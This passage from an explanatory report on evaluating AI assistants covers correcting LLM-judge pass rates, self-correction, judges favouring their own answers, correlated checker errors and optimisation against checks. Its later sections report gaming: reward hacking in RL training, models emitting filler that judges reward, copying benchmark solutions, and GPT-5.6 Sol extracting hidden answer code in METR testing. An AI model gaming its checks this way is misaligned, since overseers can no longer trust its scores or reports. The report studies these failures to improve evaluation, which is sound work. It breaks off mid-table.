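The reported rate can only range from 75% to 96%, however accurate the assistant is. If the assistant improved from 60% to 80% correct, the reported rate would rise by only 4.2 points, which a manager might reasonably dismiss as noise. When the true rate is above about 95%, the reported rate is slightly too low, because the checker wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts.

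The correction stretches this narrow range back out by dividing by 0.21, which also multiplies any sampling error in the reported rate by 4.8. With 1,000 checked answers, the margin of error is about 2 points for the reported 87.6% and nearly 10 points for the corrected 60%. If recall and specificity add up to 1, the checker is no better than chance, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

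### Uncertainty in the correction

The company doesn't know its checker's recall and specificity exactly. It has to estimate them from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this extra uncertainty. If the checker judges *n* answers, and the calibration set contains *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ incorrect ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

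[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)²

The three terms in the square brackets represent uncertainty from the limited number of checked answers, the estimate of specificity and the estimate of recall. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the whole expression. Lee and colleagues' published interval also includes slight adjustments for small samples.

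These margins are for an assistant with a true pass rate of 60%, a checker with a recall of 96%, and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers.

| Method | Specificity 25% | Specificity 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 verdicts, error rates known exactly | ±9.7 points | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000 verdicts, 200 calibration labels | ±21.8 points | ±5.2 points |
| Unlimited verdicts, 200 calibration labels | ±19.5 points | ±3.8 points |
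| 200 random human labels, no checker | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |

With the poor checker, the company would get a far better estimate by ignoring the checker's results and having people label 200 random answers. Running the checker on more answers barely helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. With the better checker, the corrected rate is more precise than an estimate from human labels alone.

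Lee and colleagues calculate that, if recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, even at the most favourable true pass rate. None of the seven checkers they tested on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human preferences between chatbots, met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the checker.

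The correction also assumes that the checker makes the same kinds of mistake on new answers as on the calibration set. It still works if the share of correct answers changes, which is an advantage over some other methods, but it fails if the faults become harder to spot. Suppose the company installs a new assistant with subtler faults, and the checker's specificity falls from 25% to 15%. If 60% of the answers are still correct, the checker passes 91.6% of them all, and the old calibration corrects this figure only to 79%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers not to reuse one model's calibration for another without a good reason.

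### How many human labels are enough?

The number of answers the company must label depends mainly on how many of them are faulty. To measure a specificity of about 90% to within 5 points, the company needs roughly 140 incorrect answers. If 7.5% of its assistant's answers are wrong, it would have to label about 1,850 random answers to find that many. Jain and colleagues' experts labelled about 5,060 pieces of feedback in an estimated 200 hours, or 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, the company would need about 74 hours.

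The company could find faults faster by labelling answers that the checker has rejected. It would still need to label a random sample of accepted answers, because these include the faults the checker missed, and to weight the two groups by their shares of all answers.

One set of human labels can be used to correct several checkers. Jain and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to the verdicts of all 14 checkers, estimating each checker's recall and specificity and the quality of each model's feedback. Without human labels, its largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model's feedback, it did about as well as the best voting rule, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five models' feedback, the error fell to 1.2 points, though each of those tests left only one model to predict.

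Other methods use no human labels. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that pulls each checker's scores towards the group's consensus. It raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it may reinforce a bias that most of the checkers share.

Corrections can also save only a limited number of human labels. Dorner and colleagues consider every unbiased method that combines some human labels with any number of machine verdicts. The best such method can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a share *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the truth. They prove that if the checker agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly, *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the checker can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

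Suppose, for example, that an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the checker judges 90 of the 100 correctly. Even if the checker catches all ten faulty answers, its ten mistakes must be rejections of correct answers, so half of its 20 rejections are false. In this case *ρ*² is 0.44, and the company would need 560 labels to get the precision that 1,000 would give it without the checker.

The limit matters most for new models that may be better than any available checker. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, checkers rarely saved more than half of the labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The proof doesn't apply when checking is easier than answering, as it may be for a checker with access to the refund policy. In the earlier example, where the assistant is right 60% of the time, a checker with 90% specificity could save up to 75% of the labels, while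 the one with 25% specificity could save only about 10%.

### What the correction can't repair

The correction applies to the total, not to individual answers. When 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, the checker with 25% specificity accepts 876 answers, of which 300 are wrong. The company can use the formula to estimate that only about 600 answers are correct, but not to identify the 300 wrong ones among those accepted. As far as the formula shows, each accepted answer has the same chance of being right, about 66%.

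A corrected pass rate can therefore help the company decide whether its assistant is good enough to release, or whether a new version is better than the old one. But correcting the rate doesn't change individual answers, so if the checker approved the five-day promise, the customer who asked about the kettle still receives it. To catch the promise, the company needs a checker with higher specificity, a second check that makes mistakes on different cases, or a person who reads the answer.

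## Can a model catch its own mistakes, and does a different model do better?

The cheapest second check is to ask the assistant to look at its own reply again. People use the word self-correction for several different procedures, which work for different reasons:

- In unaided revision, the model rereads its answer and writes a new one without any new information. The company's software might simply tell the assistant to check its reply about the kettle and fix any mistakes.
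- In revision after outside feedback, the model learns something it didn't know, such as that a test failed or that the refund policy gives no timescale.
- In self-scoring, the model judges its own answer, and software uses the verdict to accept or reject it.

### Revising without new information

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems when they had no feedback on the first attempt, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Some reported successes at self-correction had relied on the answer key, which a company doesn't have when a customer asks a question.

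Newer results are mixed, and simple arithmetic explains much of the variation. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026) shows in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* that accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*R* − *aH*

Suppose a model repairs 40% of its wrong answers (*R*) and spoils 5% of its right ones (*H*). If 60% of its answers are right at first, revision raises accuracy by 13 percentage points. If 95% are right at first, revision lowers accuracy by almost 3 points, because the model has few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to spoil. Revision helps only when initial accuracy is below *R*/(*R* + *H*), which is about 89% here.

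Zhang asked 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download) to revise their answers on three tests. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading test, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
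| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal reasoning | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, maths | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

The DeepSeek and Phi models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The DeepSeek results show that such models can still improve through revision when many of their first answers are wrong. Phi made few mistakes at first, and its score fell slightly after revision. However, about half of its first attempts hit the test's length limit, so it might do better with a higher limit. Llama 3.1 8B's starting score is far below what it usually gets on this test, so much of its gain may come from a second attempt at the problem rather than from spotting an error.

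The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions with 11 models on the reading test, and all five lowered average accuracy. Pushing the models harder to change their answers added more mistakes than corrections.

Unaided revision works best when an answer is easy to check. Stav and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed another 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about one point.

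Strong models may also gain less from being asked to check their answers because they often do so already. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The assistant could catch the mistake in its kettle reply on a second look if the refund policy is still in the conversation, because it can check the reply against the policy, which gives no timescale. Without the policy, it has only the same training that led it to promise five working days.

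### Revising after outside feedback

Outside feedback can improve both rates in the formula. If a test shows that the company's code returned 13 March when the right date was 31 March, the model has a specific error to fix, so it should repair more mistakes. Code that passes the test doesn't need changing, so the model should also spoil fewer right answers. This only works if the feedback is correct. If a claim checker wrongly flags the £40 refund, the assistant may delete a true statement.

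The feedback can even come from the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a checking system for long tasks, gives four reasons why a model can find faults in its own work:

- It can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree.
- It can concentrate on one claim at a time.
- It can look up a source or redo a calculation for that claim.
- It can follow checks that people wrote or that came out of earlier failures.

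Looking things up and recalculating are probably the most valuable of these, since they can expose a mistake that every attempt shares.

### Scoring one's own answer

Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by its gain, which is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. In the earlier example, the checker with 25% specificity accepted a set of answers that was about 66% right, compared with 60% for all answers, so its gain is about 6 points. With 90% specificity, the gain would be more than 33 points.

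Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Training models to reason made them worse at improving their own results but better at improving those of other families. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on questions it finds difficult, which it is also likely to judge poorly.

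Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found worse results in *Verification Mirage*, a study of six small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the problem again didn't help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible mistake in 79.0% of cases. When the model's own verdicts guided its revisions over five rounds, it corrected only 1.5–5.9% of its wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

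Medical images are especially difficult. Five of the models accepted wrong answers at a rate 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Larger models may do better on both.

### Does a model prefer its own answers?

A model that scores its own work might also favour it. This bias is hard to measure, since the model could be giving its own answers higher scores because they are better.

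Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores to separate the two. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained people scored each answer, and then the models scored the answers too. The researchers fitted an equation that, leaving out some details, is

model's score = *δ* + *β* × human score + *γ* (own answer) + *λ* (same family)

Here *δ* is how high the judge scores answers in general, and *β* is how closely it follows the human scores. The judge adds *γ* only to its own answers and *λ* only to those from other models in its family. If *δ* is 0, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25, the judge gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer itself and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

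GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored their own answers higher than the human scores justified, and they also favoured answers from other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The method depends on the human scores measuring real quality. If GPT-4o's scores reflect a strength in its answers that people overlooked, the equation counts the difference as bias.

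In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues raised another objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* Researchers usually look for bias in cases where a judge prefers its own answer even though the other one is better. But the judge did badly on those questions, so it may be partly guessing which answer is right.

To test for favouritism, researchers replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and kept the competing answer the same. Any preference for the substitute can't be favouritism, because the judge didn't write it. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% chance of winning, 23.3 points more than it gave the substitutes. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance, only 0.3 points more than the substitutes.

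Across 16 models, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving about a tenth that could be real favouritism. That average could be misleading for current systems because the tests used older models, and the larger ones often showed more favouritism than the smaller ones even after correcting for uncertainty.

The two methods correct for different things. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' equation allows for how good an answer is, but not for whether the judge could have answered the question. A judge that can't spot errors on hard questions would therefore seem to favour itself, because all of its own errors are on questions it got wrong. The same problem may affect another finding by Jin and colleagues, that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had written the answer itself. They allowed for lenient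 judges and for unusually convincing errors, but apparently not for whether the judge could answer the question.

A model can approve a wrong answer because it favours its own work or because it lacks the information to spot the error. Hiding who wrote the answer might reduce favouritism, but a checker that lacks information needs to be given more.

Self-scoring could also distort a company's reports of its progress. Suppose an AI developer asks its own model to rate how much of the company's research the model leads. If the model overrates its share by the same amount every month, a rise in the ratings still reflects a real increase, but each rating is too high. Comparing the model's ratings with human ratings of a random sample of the work would show whether the model overrates its share.

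### The chance that two checkers both miss a fault

Using a different model as the checker avoids a model's bias towards its own answers. But the checker may still miss mistakes that the assistant missed, and two checkers together may not catch much more than one.

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of faults. Give a checker a score of 1 when it misses a fault and 0 when it catches it. Its average score is *m*, and the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). If *P* is the chance that both miss the same fault, the correlation between their misses is

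*r* = (*P* − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*))

Solving for *P* gives

*P* = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0, as it is when they are independent, both miss 1% of faults. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If *r* is 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second checker catches nothing new.

One advantage of correlation is that the checkers' false alarms also overlap, so the company holds back fewer good answers. If two checkers each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, and the company holds back anything either one flags, it holds back 9.75% of good answers when the false alarms are independent and 7.4% when their correlation is 0.5.

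### How often different models fail together

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, June 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This happened more often with models from the same developer, and with more accurate models even when they came from different developers. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this, since accurate models will tend to agree when the key is wrong.

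The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't *r*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured *r* for three strong recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With an 8% error rate, the formula predicts that two of them will both be wrong on 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

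Two other studies measured *r* for larger groups of judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used models from seven families, and *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts. The last column of the table applies the two-checker formula to each result, but this is only a rough guide because the studies counted all wrong verdicts, including false alarms.

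| Judges | Correlation of errors | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Different small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 2.8% |
| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 6.0% |

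The low correlation in the first row suggests that a weak checker can sometimes be a better partner than a strong one. For checkers with different miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

*P* = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Suppose a strong checker misses 8% of faults. If its partner also misses 8% and *r* is 0.56, 4.8% of faults get past both. If its partner misses 34% but *r* is only 0.07, 3.6% get past both. The weaker partner would probably raise many more false alarms, so the company would need a way to settle disagreements.

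Even checkers that work very differently can make the same mistakes. The checker Jev returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that when Jev was most confident and wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Passing Jev's less certain verdicts to one of these models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to decide which verdicts to pass on. Some of the shared errors may come from different marking standards, because the judges usually gave lower marks than the human raters.

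The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they shouldn't go into the two-checker formula. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. By this measure, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, and a surprising outcome would give even sensible forecasters large errors in the same direction.

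*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The test used 150 errors planted in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. But that wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

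Song also found that a small, cheap model from another developer did no better than the original model, which suggests that being different isn't enough to make a model a better checker. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because Song worked alone and couldn't verify many of the same-model records.

### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of the programs produce. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs.

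Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program, and each went through a million automated tests, as the engineer Jack Ganssle describes on his blog. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report that the individual versions were extremely reliable. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99% confidence.

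The programmers worked separately, so copying is an unlikely explanation. Some inputs were probably easy to get wrong. Language models face such inputs too, and they also learn from much of the same text. Hossain and colleagues found that allowing for the difficulty of each question hardly changed the correlation between leading models on their main test. But they judged difficulty by how well small models did, which may be a poor guide to what leading models find hard.

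Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion applied only to the one programming problem they had tested. Extra versions can still catch some failures, but engineers can't multiply the failure rates to work out how often the versions will fail together. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, both may fail together more often than once in 100 million.

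Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. The issue matters again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. If one model writes all the versions, their mistakes will probably overlap even more than those of separate human teams.

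### Panels of judges

A panel takes a vote among several models. If the average correlation between *n* judges' errors is *r*, the panel contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would barely help, because the equivalent number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6.

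Kohli tested the panel on three sets of language questions, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. On two sets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. On the third, the panel scored 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%, although a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have scored about 94%. When all nine judges agreed on that set, they were wrong about one time in eleven. People often disagree on these questions, and Kohli counted the majority answer from 100 annotators as correct, so panels may do better on clearer questions.

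*SynthAVE* found a more favourable result for panels. Its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they were more accurate than any single judge. Panels can also be useful when a company lacks the human labels needed to find out which judge is best, because they protect it from choosing a particularly bad one. But unanimous approval from nine models is much weaker evidence than it seems.

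More independent votes don't always produce a more accurate result. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number of independent votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with an effective number of 1.4.

### Debate between models

In a debate, models respond to each other's arguments before a judge decides. This may help the judge recognise a flaw that it wouldn't have found alone. For example, if one debater quotes the refund policy, the judge could see that the policy doesn't mention five working days. But if all the debaters treat the five-day claim as true, none is likely to question it.

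Debate can also make the models less independent, because each one sees the others' responses. Song describes a pilot study in which reviewers who could see earlier conclusions merely confirmed them. In another of Song's experiments, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more faults. Neither report has been peer reviewed, but recording each model's verdict before it sees the others' is an easy precaution. Someone should also be assigned to question claims that everyone accepts. *VeriHarness* uses a separate challenger for this, so that a claim can still be checked when attempts agree on it.

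### Different evidence and exact tools

Changing the model doesn't help if every checker relies on the same faulty evidence, such as an out-of-date refund policy. For this fault, *r* is close to 1 even if the checkers come from different developers. A checker that can see which returns the warehouse has recently refused might catch the mistake.

Jin and colleagues show that one model can also check itself better by gathering evidence in a more careful way. Their method, MirageCheck, has four steps:

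1. The model answers the question again without seeing its original answer.
2. If the answers differ, it identifies a visible detail that would show which one is right.
3. A fresh session reports on that detail without seeing either answer.
4. The model keeps the original answer only if the report supports it.

On average, this reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the original answer. The method can also reject correct answers. In an earlier trial of the same idea, the check caught 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers but rejected 12.1% of correctly accepted ones.

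An exact tool, such as a calculator, is usually a more independent check than another language model. Whatever makes a model misread the return policy won't make a calculator add 30 days incorrectly, although a model may still give the calculator the wrong delivery date.

The company could check the five-day promise by looking up how long its last thousand card refunds took. If most took eight days, the promise is wrong, even if every model on a panel would have approved it.

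## What happens when a system is optimised to pass its check?

Every check measures a stand-in for quality, such as written criteria or a limited set of test inputs, so some wrong answers pass. When a company selects answers because they pass, or trains a model to pass more often, it favours right answers but also the wrong answers that its checker accepts.

### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose an assistant gets 20% of its answers right, and its checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. With one attempt per question, the company delivers a right answer 19% of the time (0.2 × 0.95), a wrong answer 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1) and nothing otherwise. If the assistant instead retries until something passes, and its attempts are independent, the share of questions that end in a wrong answer is

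(1 − *a*)*f* / (*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

where *a* is the share of attempts that are right, *r* the share of right answers accepted and *f* the share of wrong answers accepted. Here that is 0.08 / 0.27, or about 30%.

| Attempts that are right | Attempts allowed | Right answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 8% | 73% |
| 20% | 3 | 43% | 18% | 39% |
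| 20% | No limit | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | 1 | 85.5% | 1% | 13.5% |
| 90% | No limit | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

Every row uses the same checker, so the assistant's quality determines whether unlimited retries are fairly safe or quite dangerous.

In this example, 30% of the delivered answers are wrong however many attempts the company allows. In practice, answers that pass on later attempts are usually more likely to be wrong, because the easy questions pass first. Suppose the assistant gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and half the questions are of each kind. About 8% of the answers that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 19% on the second and nearly 30% on the fifth. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the company should stop after two attempts.

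*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same pattern in programming. The researchers let models retry until their code passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much larger set to check whether the code worked. When weaker models' code passed the standard tests, it failed the larger set more often, and some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free, and sometimes zero when mistakes did a lot of harm. The researchers would have missed all of this if they had also used the standard tests to measure the final results.

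Real attempts aren't fully independent. An assistant that repeats a rejected answer gains nothing from retrying. If the software shows the assistant the checker's objection, the assistant may correct the mistake or reword it in a way the checker accepts.

### Training on the answers that pass

Unlike retrying, training changes the model, which can change how often the checker is wrong. Suppose that out of every 100 answers, 20 are right, 75 are plainly wrong and five are wrong but persuasive. The checker accepts 95% of the right answers, 4% of the plainly wrong ones and all of the persuasive ones. It therefore accepts eight of the 80 wrong answers, or 10%, as before. In each round, the developer trains the model to reproduce the mix of answers that passed.

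| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | Answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 86% | 64% |
| 2 | 78% | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 59% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 24% | 99% | almost 100% |

Training helps a lot at first because it removes the plainly wrong answers. Persuasive wrong answers then slowly replace right ones, because the checker accepts them slightly more often. If the checker accepted only 90% of the persuasive wrong answers, right answers would eventually replace them instead. When a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the check, researchers call it reward hacking.

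Real training is less tidy. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. For a group of eight and a checker that only accepts or rejects, the boost for an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

where *q* is the share of the group that the checker accepts. The boost is about 2.5 for the only accepted answer in a group, but 0.54 if six of the eight pass. A wrong answer that gets through therefore has most influence on hard questions, where it has little competition.

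In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which fault a model would exploit first. They multiplied how often the model produced each kind of empty answer by how often the checker accepted it. If 2% of a model's answers contain a trick that works 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about three times in a batch of 256 answers. A trick that works 95% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of answers is rewarded about once in four batches.

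This product correctly predicted the first exploited trick in all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, while the checker's error rate alone did so in six. Exploitation occurred only on hard questions. The model almost never produced these tricks naturally, so the researchers had planted them beforehand. Their experiment is good evidence about which trick a model will exploit first, but it doesn't show how often models find tricks unaided.

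A checker's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will resist exploitation during training. Lyu and colleagues compared two related checkers on hard questions. The model exploited the more accurate one (97.9%) in all three runs and the less accurate one (93.3%) in only one. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that real checkers did worse in training than simulated checkers that had similar or lower accuracy but made random errors, because a model can learn to exploit systematic mistakes.

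### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, using the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, and many answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make its score fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

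*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), separates two causes of reward hacking, one of which is error by the checker. They measured the share of criteria newly satisfied by a model, according to the checker used in training, that a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

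The other cause is an incomplete rubric. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as particular facts or disclaimers, and only 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Even when the model's medical training used the stronger checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

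Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge so they could tell what a model was exploiting. In six of eight settings, the score that included the bonus from the bias rose while the score without it stalled or fell. Training without a planted bias raised one model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. Training the same model with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise lowered its score from 42.8 to 36.1.

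*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a more obvious failure. During one training run, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only short introductory phrases, which the judge kept rewarding.

A company can cause the same problem without training a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes software that automatically rewrote an assistant's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the software told the assistant to begin every explanation with stock text full of them. If the support company kept whichever instructions scored highest with its checker, its assistant could end up mentioning "our refund policy" in every reply while still promising five working days.

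### Faulty tests in coding benchmarks

Exact tests can also reward the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, and a model passes a task if its code change passes tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Most of the flaws were tests that rejected correct work. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned.

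The 59.4% applies to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it tested could recall details of some tasks or their solutions. Higher scores had therefore come to depend partly on what a model remembered from its training data.

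OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the overall share at about 30%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

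The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or already known the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

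### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats on a test, the result can be almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

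| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
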